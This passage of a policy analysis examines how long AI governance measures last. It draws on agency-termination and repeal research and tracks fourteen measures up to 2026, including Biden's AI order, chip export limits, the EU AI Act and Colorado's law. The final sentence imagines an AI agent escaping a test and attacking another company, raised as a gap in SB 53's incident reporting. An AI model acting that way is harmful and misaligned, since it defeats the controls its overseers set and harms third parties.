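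A judge ordered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to keep requesting money from the Federal Reserve, and the bureau asked for $145 million for one quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *US CFPB Asks $145M From Fed To Carry Out Its Authorities*. On September 25, 2026, a court in Oregon became the third to reject the argument that the Fed can fund the bureau only from profits, and the first to hold that refusing to request the money violated the Constitution, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

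Vought also tried to dismiss 90 percent of the staff. The bureau had about 1,700 employees when Trump returned to office. By March 2026 it had 1,174, and a revised plan would have left 556. ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused in June to let the layoffs begin. The administration has turned to methods that are harder to challenge. Cai's *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans* (2026) describes an order for all staff to move to Washington, which will probably make many resign, and the nomination of a vocal critic to lead the bureau.

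Insulation has kept the bureau open through almost two years of attempts to close it. An office like CAISI would be unlikely to survive similar attempts. Insulation has done less to protect the bureau's work: in 2025 the bureau dropped many of its lawsuits against financial companies, and courts rarely force an agency to bring a case. A statute could close the funding gap by making the payment automatic, but that would not protect an agency from hostile appointments.

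The bureau's employees' union sued over the layoffs, and 22 states and the District of Columbia sued over its funding. They could win because Congress had written the bureau's duties and funding into law. No statute orders CAISI to test anything, so a union or state that sued over its closure would have little to rely on. The House Science Committee's bill would give CAISI such duties, but only for five years.

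## What past government programs show about survival

To learn how often agencies close and how much a statute helps them survive, political scientists have compiled long lists of agencies, programs and laws and recorded what happened to each. Cases like the Office of Technology Assessment and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cannot answer these questions, because they are two agencies among hundreds and are well known only because powerful people attacked them.

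### Measuring how long things last

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 421 he counted had closed, which supported the common belief that government agencies rarely close. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's method misses agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

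Another difficulty is that many agencies are still open, so their full lifespans are unknown. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, handles this by estimating a hazard rate for each year of an agency's life. The hazard rate is the share of agencies open at the start of that year that close during it.

Suppose a government opens seven testing offices in January 2020 and three more in January 2021, and a researcher stops counting at the end of 2022. Two of the ten close in their first year, so the first-year risk is 20 percent. Two of the remaining eight close in their second year, a risk of 25 percent. The three newer offices are still open but have not had a third year, so the researcher leaves them out of the third-year calculation. One of the other three closes in its third year, a risk of 33 percent.

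The chance that an office lasts three years is therefore 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67, or 40 percent. Five of the ten offices are still open, but 50 percent would be too high an estimate because three of those five have not yet been open for three years. Excluding those three would give two in seven, or 29 percent, which is too low because it ignores the two years they survived.

Small differences in an agency's yearly risk of being terminated add up. An agency with a 3 percent risk each year has a 74 percent chance of lasting ten years. If a hostile president raises the risk to 5 percent, the chance falls to 60 percent.

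### A change of party

Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the government's official manual, which lists closed agencies as well as open ones. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59 percent (Lewis's text gives 62), or about 3.8 percent a year. He counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it outright or changed its name, location and functions together, so CAISI's name changes alone would not count as an ending.

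Jordan Ragusa tracked landmark laws passed between 1951 and 2006 and summarized the study in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). He counted a law as repealed once Congress formally removed at least one of its provisions. The table gives the main estimates from both studies.

| Condition | What ends | Change in the risk | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president's party differs from that of the president when the agency began | Agency | Up about 67 percent | Lewis |
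| One party controls Congress and the White House | Agency | About doubled | Lewis |
| The country is at war | Agency | About two and a half times as high | Lewis |
| Congress created the agency by statute | Agency | About halved | Lewis |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | Agency | No clear change | Lewis |
| Different parties control Congress and the White House | Part of a landmark law | Down 25 percent | Ragusa, on LegBranch |
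| The party that passed the law still has a majority in at least one chamber | Part of a landmark law | Down 20 percent | Ragusa, on LegBranch |

An agency is most likely to be ended when one party created it while controlling the whole government and the other party then wins the same control. Lewis added the separate effects together and found that the yearly risk rises by 236 percent, to about 3.4 times its original level. But effects multiply in this kind of model, so his estimates imply nearly five times the original risk. The risk also rises when the party that created the agency controls the whole government, which suggests that an agency's supporters sometimes end it by merging it into something else.

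In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that terminations, restructurings and significant funding changes were common among federal programs. They expected a Congress to be most likely to terminate, transform or cut a program when its party makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that created the program. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that the data covered all 2,059 programs established between 1971 and 2003, and that changes came faster when control of Congress had switched. Terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration. Because the study includes funding, it captures some weakening that a count of terminations would miss.

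Congress repealed major laws most often when the majority party was united and had won power after a long time in the minority, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). The finding comes from Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's search of newspapers and reference books for major repeals between 1877 and 2012. The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 had been the minority in one or both chambers for ten years. For a majority in that position, an increase of one standard deviation in party unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 percent. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, unity made no difference.

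Ragusa and Birkhead measured a party's time in the minority by counting the chambers it did not control in each Congress over the previous ten years, for a maximum of ten. The Republicans of 1995 had a count of nine. If Republicans won back both houses in 2028, their count would be six. A federal AI law passed in 2027 would therefore face a majority less likely to repeal it than the one that repealed New Deal statutes after 1994, provided the party was no more united than it was then.

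The Affordable Care Act shows that a law can lose a provision and still survive. In 2010, Ragusa estimated a 52 percent chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision if Republicans won only the House, and a 69 percent chance for the Congress after that if they won Congress and the presidency. The estimates are high mainly because he guessed that the law had 1,300 provisions. Congress did repeal one in 2011, a tax-reporting rule that some Democrats also disliked. But Republicans failed to repeal the act in 2017, when they controlled both chambers and the presidency. *Congress in Reverse* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2020) attributes this failure to disagreement within the party.

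### Laws that both parties write

Supporters of an AI law often hope that votes from both parties will protect it. The evidence is divided, partly because researchers have measured different things.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that Congress amended significant laws sooner when diverse coalitions had written them than when strong, united ones had. A report on their later research in the Grantome grants database adds that laws lasted longer when the House and Senate were ideologically similar and when the laws were less divisive and less complex. A united majority can write the law it wants and protect it, but a mixed coalition leaves disagreements in the text that somebody will want to reopen.

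Ragusa found nearly the opposite for repeal. Laws passed under divided government were less likely to be repealed, although the difference appeared only when he followed them for long enough. Both findings can be true, because when each party got something from a law, neither has much reason to abolish it, but both may want to renegotiate it. If a Democratic Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027 and President Trump signed it, these studies suggest that Congress would amend it fairly soon but be less likely to repeal any of it outright.

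An early amendment can strengthen a law. Maltzman and Shipan counted changes that strengthened laws as well as changes that weakened them, so the 1939 repair of Social Security would count as instability on their measure. A law whose compute threshold goes out of date could be damaged more by a decade without amendment than by an early change.

In a later article with Mark and Zilis, Maltzman and Shipan found that judges were also more likely to interpret a law if it came from a divided government or from two chambers that disagreed. Clauses that let the rest of a law stand if a court strikes down one part made no difference to how soon the law reached the courts, according to the Grantome report.

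The companion report on Grantome points out that people have good reason not to invest in complying with a law if they expect Congress to rescind or revise it soon. A developer that expects an audit rule to last two years will not build a test laboratory for it, and the rule then has fewer defenders.

### Legal form and insulation

Lewis's estimate that a statute roughly halves an agency's risk of termination is the best statistical support for writing CAISI into law. A statutory agency is harder for a president to close, and it can build support on the committees that write its law and its budget.

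The estimate probably overstates how much the statute itself protects an agency. Congress writes statutes for agencies that a majority already wants, so some of the protection may come from that support. Britain's AI institute, which has prospered without a statute because both main parties wanted it, fits this explanation. Kaufman found no difference between agencies with and without statutes, but his sample left out so many closures that his result is weaker evidence.

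Agency rules can be very vulnerable after a change of party. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) counts a record 22 resolutions that Congress passed and President Trump signed in 2025 to overturn actions by Biden's agencies. Thirteen of them overturned rules that agencies had submitted in the last 60 legislative days of the previous Congress. In 2021, Democrats used the Congressional Review Act against three of the first Trump administration's rules. If an agency finished an AI licensing rule in a president's final months, the next Congress could use the Act to overturn it.

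There is less evidence that insulating agencies from politicians helps them last. Lewis did not test this and left the question to later research. He did see a problem for Moe's argument. If new majorities often close agencies, an agency's internal structure offers no protection once the whole agency is gone. Lewis suggested that detailed statutes, required procedures and budget arrangements might protect a policy better. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from outside the annual budget has worked roughly as he expected, but it is a single case.

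### Whether the type of policy matters

None of these findings is based on Lowi's four policy types or Wilson's division between concentrated and diffuse costs, so they neither refute nor directly support the claim that a policy's type determines how long it lasts. A prediction such as "compute subsidies outlast licences" still depends on theory and individual histories.

Ragusa and Birkhead come closest to a test because they compared policy areas. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed war laws soon after the war ended. This suggests that a windfall tax would be vulnerable to repeal, and the oil windfall tax fits the pattern. So does the excess profits tax of 1950, one of Lowi's cases. It was both a tax law and a Korean War law, and Congress let it expire at the end of 1953.

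But "tax law" falls under more than one of Lowi's types, since it covers both redistributive income taxes and distributive tax breaks. The simple-majority budget procedure cannot explain much of the pattern either, because Congress created it in 1974 and the data begin in 1877. Congress may just revisit taxes more often than other subjects because it always needs money.

*The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt 2014) studies one kind of benefit, and *What drives program terminations for the federal government?* (Kasdin and McCann 2022) studies program endings across the government. To test Lowi's theory, recoding an existing list of programs would take less work than building a new one. People who did not know the outcomes could sort the 2,059 programs by type, and a survival analysis could then compare the types while adjusting for party control, size and legal form. Most federal programs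 hand out money, so the list would contain many subsidies and few licences. A fair comparison would also need a list of regulatory statutes.

The view that industry money and public opposition decide whether a policy survives has not been tested much better. The strong effect of party control fits that view, but party control only roughly measures whether a law's supporters or opponents are in power. It doesn't measure how much the industry spent or how many voters cared. Ragusa did include the share of Americans who called an issue the country's most important problem, and he listed low public concern about health care among the obstacles to repeal. For AI, low concern could instead threaten a policy's survival, if the companies a licensing office regulates were the only ones paying attention to it.

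### How far the results carry over to AI

These results come from the United States, where the political system makes repeal unusually hard. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a statute without help from any other party, so putting a policy in statute may protect it less. Repealing the European Union's AI Act would need the agreement of several institutions, so that law may be more secure.

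The studies also count only endings that are easy to see, such as closures and repeals. Data like Lewis's would still count an agency as surviving after it stopped bringing cases, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in 2025, and Ragusa's would do the same for a licensing law that nobody enforces. Lewis left out offices too small for the government manual, which could exclude an office of CAISI's size. If weak enforcement is common, all the estimates of how long measures survive at full strength are too high.

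Party turnover may predict the survival of AI policies less well than it did for the programs of the 1970s, because both parties are split over how to regulate the industry. A testing law could become safer if a Republican who distrusts AI companies succeeds a Democratic president. If opposition to the industry becomes a Democratic cause, party turnover should predict survival as it did in the 1970s.

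The speed of AI development is harder to allow for. In Ragusa's data, the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then fell. One possible reason is elections, since opponents may need several of them to win control of the House, Senate and White House. Faster technology would not change that, and a frontier AI law passed in 2027 would be most at risk of repeal around 2037. Another possible reason is that laws take about a decade to go out of date. If so, a law built around the models of 2027 could be most at risk within two or three years, before its auditors and officials had time to become an organized group.

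## What has happened to frontier AI measures since 2023

Governments have adopted too few frontier AI measures for a survival analysis like Lewis's, but enough for a rough test of the three views. By December 2026, governments had revoked two of the fourteen measures below, weakened five, strengthened three and left four intact.

| Measure | Type | Legal form | Main defenders | Change of party since? | Status in December 2026 |
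|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | Distributive | Statute and contracts | Chip makers, legislators from their states | Yes | Strengthened: larger tax credit |
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Regulatory | Executive order | Biden officials, safety and civil-rights groups | Yes | Revoked, January 2025 |
| Limits on advanced chip sales to China, October 2023 | Regulatory | Agency rule | China hawks in both parties | Yes | Weakened: some H200 sales allowed |
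| US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), November 2023 | Constituent | Commerce Department decision | Its staff, some developers, House Science Committee | Yes | Weakened: still tests models, but no longer reports on each one |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Constituent | Government decision | Both main parties | Yes | Strengthened |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models, 2024 | Regulatory | EU regulation | European Parliament, AI Office | No | Intact |
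| EU AI Act, duties on high-risk uses, 2024 | Regulatory | EU regulation | Rights groups, unions | No | Weakened: deferred |
| Colorado AI law, May 2024 | Regulatory | State statute | Unions, consumer groups | No | Weakened: replaced before it took effect |
| New Jersey data center tax credit, 2024 | Distributive | State statute | Data center developers | No | Weakened: half canceled |
| Limits on US investment in Chinese technology, October 2024 | Regulatory | Agency rule, then statute | China hawks in both parties | Yes | Strengthened |
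| Diffusion rule on chip exports, January 2025 | Regulatory | Agency rule | Biden officials | Yes | Revoked, May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Regulatory | State statute | Safety groups, Anthropic | No | Intact |
| Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, December 2025 | Constituent | Executive order | White House, some AI investors | No | Intact, partly carried out |
| Executive Order 14409 on frontier models, June 2026 | Regulatory | Executive order | White House, security agencies | No | Intact |

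The EU AI Act has two rows because its duties on models and its duties on high-risk uses had different outcomes. The high-risk duties, like Colorado's law, concern decisions such as hiring and lending more than frontier models, but many of the same companies lobbied about them. The CHIPS Act became law in 2022, but officials awarded most of its grants later. None of these governments has adopted a windfall tax on AI, so the table has no redistributive measure.

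The table omits the permitting law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, because nobody has had time to challenge it. Its drafters did plan for challenges, however. The law limits the government's power to revoke permits that earlier administrations granted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

### Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to share the results of their safety tests and describe how they protected the model from theft. The order also gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, such as writing rules for their own use of AI.

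The reports that Biden's 2023 executive order required from AI developers were a small burden, and the largest developers had already promised to share much of the information voluntarily. Opposition came mainly from technology investors and Republicans, who thought the order would slow innovation and disliked its provisions on discrimination. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office.

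The reporting duty rested only on Biden's executive order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it did not finalize the rule before Biden left office, so Trump could end the duty by revoking the order. Nobody lost income when the reports stopped, and developers saved some staff time. The public lost information that the government had never promised to publish.

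The order's work inside the government lasted longer. Officials kept the AI Safety Institute under a new name and rewrote the rules on agencies' use of AI rather than abolishing them. Biden had ordered a separate framework for AI in national security, which listed prohibited and high-risk uses. It was still in force in December 2025, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). That month Congress told the Pentagon to write, by June 2027, its own framework for assessing AI models, but did not ask for a similar list of prohibited uses.

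Companies' duties therefore ended on the first day, while most of the offices and internal rules survived in some form. The order's legal form cannot explain this difference, since the president could have ended the offices and rules just as easily. Lowi's policy types explain it better, although the new administration also had its own reasons to keep offices that test models.

### Chip export licences

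American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Biden administration tightened the limits a year later. In its last week in office it issued the diffusion rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. About 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, countries under US arms embargoes could not buy them, and most other countries faced a cap.

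Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced AI chips to many countries. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, campaigned against the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. No company had yet reorganized its business around the caps, and the countries that the rule favored did not defend it in Washington.

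The limits on chip sales to China lasted longer but also loosened. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the conditions included a third-party review and limits tied to Nvidia's sales to American customers. Trump also required that the government receive 25 percent of the sales, which gives officials a financial reason to keep approving them.

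By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments, so the licences have had much less practical effect than the number of approved chips would suggest.

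Security hawks in both parties tried to put stricter limits on chip exports into law. Their first serious attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. It passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed. Its sponsor, Republican Senator Jim Banks, later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

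That same defense bill kept a different limit on China, a 2024 Treasury rule that restricts American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. Congress wrote the rule into law, extended it to supercomputing, hypersonic weapons and five more countries, and provided $150 million for implementation, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). The investment limits and the GAIN AI Act were both regulatory, and many of the same hawks supported them. But the investment limits spread their cost over many funds, few of which still had much business in Chinese AI, whereas the GAIN AI Act threatened one very rich company. This comparison is the closest thing in the record to a controlled test, and it favors the view that the strength of each side decides the outcome.

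The hawks tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review certain export licences for advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. That version would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting a licence, and Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president wanted.

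The bill divided Republicans. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post accusing it of limiting the president's authority, and the activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use it to "greenlight sales of these chips to China". Representative Brian Mast, its Republican sponsor, dismissed such criticism as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points". In September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get the chip limits dropped from the new defense bill, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They argued that broad limits would encourage China to develop its own chips faster.

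Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Sponsors from both parties pushed to keep the chip limits in the defense bill.

On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the sponsors needed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill. The three are the AI OVERWATCH Act; the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress had yet to vote on the package. The AI OVERWATCH Act now includes a ban on sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent.

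Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so a ban would mostly restrict later presidents, or Trump himself if he changed his mind. The safeguard on H200 sales is weaker because officials would still decide each licence. The industry also kept some influence over the details. For example, the Dutch equipment maker ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright.

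### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act took effect in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most capable models have further safety duties. Rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or judges creditworthiness, were originally due to apply from August 2026.

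In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the EU AI Act. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk AI systems. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the act and that Washington had raised concerns about it. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" and would give time to finish the technical standards that companies needed. More than 100 civil-society groups and unions asked the Commission to abandon the wider package of digital reforms.

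The Commission's explanation could still be true despite the lobbying, since the standards were late and some member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the act. But lobbying and these delays are hard to separate as causes, because companies write much of the technical material in European standards and could benefit from slow progress.

Negotiators missed their late April 2026 target because they disagreed about AI inside regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached agreement on May 7. The European Parliament passed the amendment in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The high-risk duties will apply from December 2, 2027, for most uses and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

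In return, supporters of the act got a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, which Parliament secured after a scandal over sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), legislators also restored a strict test for using sensitive personal data to look for bias, which the Commission had wanted to relax. Industry won an exemption from the act's direct high-risk rules for AI in machinery.

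The delay could permanently exempt some systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the act's duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Under the old date, a recruitment tool first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet the full requirements. Under the new one, private employers could still be using the same tool in 2032 without its developer ever having met them, although Legal 500 notes that systems for public authorities follow a separate rule.

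In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" because the act still places what she considers excessive demands on high-risk AI.

Legislators did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, although the companies' letter had asked for that too. They also gave the AI Office sole supervision of certain systems built on such models. The office can now inspect companies and fine them up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

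Duties of this type should have been more vulnerable than the high-risk rules, because their costs fall on a few very rich developers. They may have survived because developers had already been complying for ten months when legislators voted, and several had signed a code of practice that explained how. Another possible reason is that most of these developers are American, while the high-risk rules would have affected thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers with votes and contacts in every member state.

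### Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 205, required companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, housing or loans to assess the AI's effects and guard against discrimination. Soon after Governor Jared Polis signed it, he, its main sponsor and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, promised in a letter to change it. The Colorado Sun (2026) attributes the promise to concerns from the technology industry.

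Some leaders of the party that passed Colorado's 2024 AI law also opposed it. In 2025 Polis, Weiser, Senator Michael Bennet, two other members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, all Democrats, pressed the legislature to delay the law, according to Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*. After legislators failed to agree on changes and postponed the law to June 2026, Polis appointed an 18-member group to write a replacement, and it met partly in private.

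Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law on April 9, 2026, arguing that it would force developers to change their models' answers to suit the state's opinions. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case. This was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since Trump's December 2025 order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The Justice Department objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On April 27 a magistrate judge stayed enforcement.

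Senate Bill 189 was introduced four days later, passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and became law on May 14. It repealed the 2024 provisions and enacted new ones (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Companies no longer have to assess their systems for discrimination or run risk programs. They must tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, correct false data, and offer a human review if the decision goes against them. Until 2030, companies whose violations can be fixed get 60 days to fix them before the attorney general can sue.

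Business groups and the state's ACLU supported the bill, according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The Colorado AFL-CIO wanted to restore the discrimination assessments and remove the 60-day period, but its director told legislators that "this may be the best we can do right now". A coalition that includes the union federation praised the bill as a first step. The unions had little to bargain with by then, because a court had halted the old law and its enforcer disliked it.

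The argument then moved to the rules, as Edelman would have expected. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 more months before companies had to comply (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, joined consumer advocates in asking for stricter rules. Colorado adopted its rules on November 19, more than two and a half years after it passed the country's first broad AI law, which nobody has yet had to obey. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general may not enforce them until 14 days after the court rules on any new motion from xAI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

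### Scoring the three views

Eleven measures can be scored. This excludes SB 53 and Trump's two orders, because the officials who made them are still in office and nobody has seriously tried to repeal them. A measure is scored as "held" if it was intact or stronger in December 2026, and as "slipped" if officials had weakened or revoked it. Testing each view also requires a rule simple enough to apply consistently.

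- On the type view, subsidies hold and rules that impose costs on companies slip. An agency stays open, though it may lose money or powers.
- On the design view, a measure holds if only a legislature can undo it and people are already complying with it or receiving its money. Otherwise it slips.
- On the contest view, which looks at industry money and public opposition, a measure slips if a rich opponent fights it while voters are not watching, or if voters turn against it. Otherwise it holds.

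| Measure | Outcome | Type view | Design view | Contest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act | Held | Right | Right | Right |
| Biden's AI order | Slipped | Right | Right | Right |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Slipped | Right | Right | Right |
| Diffusion rule | Slipped | Right | Right | Right |
| EU high-risk duties | Slipped | Right | Right | Right |
| Colorado AI law | Slipped | Right | Right | Right |
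| US AI Safety Institute | Slipped | Right | Right | Wrong |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Held | Right | Wrong | Right |
| New Jersey tax credit | Slipped | Wrong | Right | Right |
| EU general-purpose model duties | Held | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Limits on investment in China | Held | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| **Total right** | | **8 of 11** | **9 of 11** | **9 of 11** |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a prediction that every measure would slip would be right for seven of the 11. All three views are right about the same six measures, so those six cannot help anyone choose between them.

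Agencies are also an easier test for the type view than for the others, because the type view counts as right whenever the agency stays open. Without the two agencies, the type view scores 6 of 9, while the design and contest views each score 8 of 9.

The views differ on the remaining five measures. New Jersey canceled half of a subsidy. Subsidies should be safe under the type view, but no one had yet received the canceled half. The British institute prospered without a statute because no major party or company opposed it. Only the design view is right about the EU's duties on models, and only the contest view is right about the investment limits.

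One pattern in the table supports the design view more than the totals do. Opponents attacked three regulatory measures before companies had to comply (the diffusion rule, the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's law), and none of them held. Of the four regulatory measures that were already operating, two held. Colorado gave companies 21 months to prepare and the EU gave them two years, so lobbyists had that long to argue for a delay. SB 53, by contrast, took effect three months after Newsom signed it.

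Measures can also lose their backers' support while those backers are still in power, a pattern that fits none of the views particularly well. Four of the scored measures never faced a change of party, yet officials weakened three of them. Democrats in Colorado and New Jersey undid their own laws, and the Commission president who proposed the AI Act in 2021 later proposed deferring part of it.

### How much the coding matters

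The US AI Safety Institute counts as weakened because its reports were halted and its directors changed. A reasonable person could call it intact, since its budget and testing agreements survived. Reclassifying it as intact would break the tie, lowering the design view to 8 of 11 and raising the contest view to 10.

Other disputes matter less. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as a refinement, and Raposo would probably say that the EU's high-risk duties are intact. Coding either measure as intact would lower every view's score by one point, so the ranking would not change. Calling Colorado's law revoked, which is legally accurate, would not change any score.

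The code for the chip licences could change within weeks. If Congress passes the defense bill, the limits on China will arguably be stronger than in 2023, and every view will have been wrong about them under the rules above. A supporter of the contest view could answer that the Nvidia scandal changed the balance of power, which is probably true but explains the outcome only after the fact.

All three scoring rules have this problem, because I wrote them knowing how each measure had turned out. A stricter test would have people write the rules now and apply them to measures whose outcomes are still unknown, such as SB 53.

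The 11 measures are not independent either, so they provide less evidence than 11 unrelated ones would. Two rows come from the EU AI Act, three concern China and involve many of the same senators, and the measures share politicians, lobbyists and news events. The scores also depend on which measures are included. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a federal law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, is intact. Adding it would give the design and contest views another point each, but it has little to do with frontier models.

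The status column mostly describes what the law requires, and officials may do much less. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could verify implementation for fewer than 40 percent of the 45 federal AI requirements it examined. If enforcement is equally patchy elsewhere, some measures marked "intact" are weaker than they seem.

Three years is also a short time to judge durability, since in Ragusa's study the risk that Congress would repeal part of a law rose for about ten years. Only two of the 14 measures here are formally gone, and seven have not yet faced a change of the party in power. California will have a new governor in January 2027, and state officials are already preparing amendments to SB 53. According to LawAI, three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm, so an AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company may not count.
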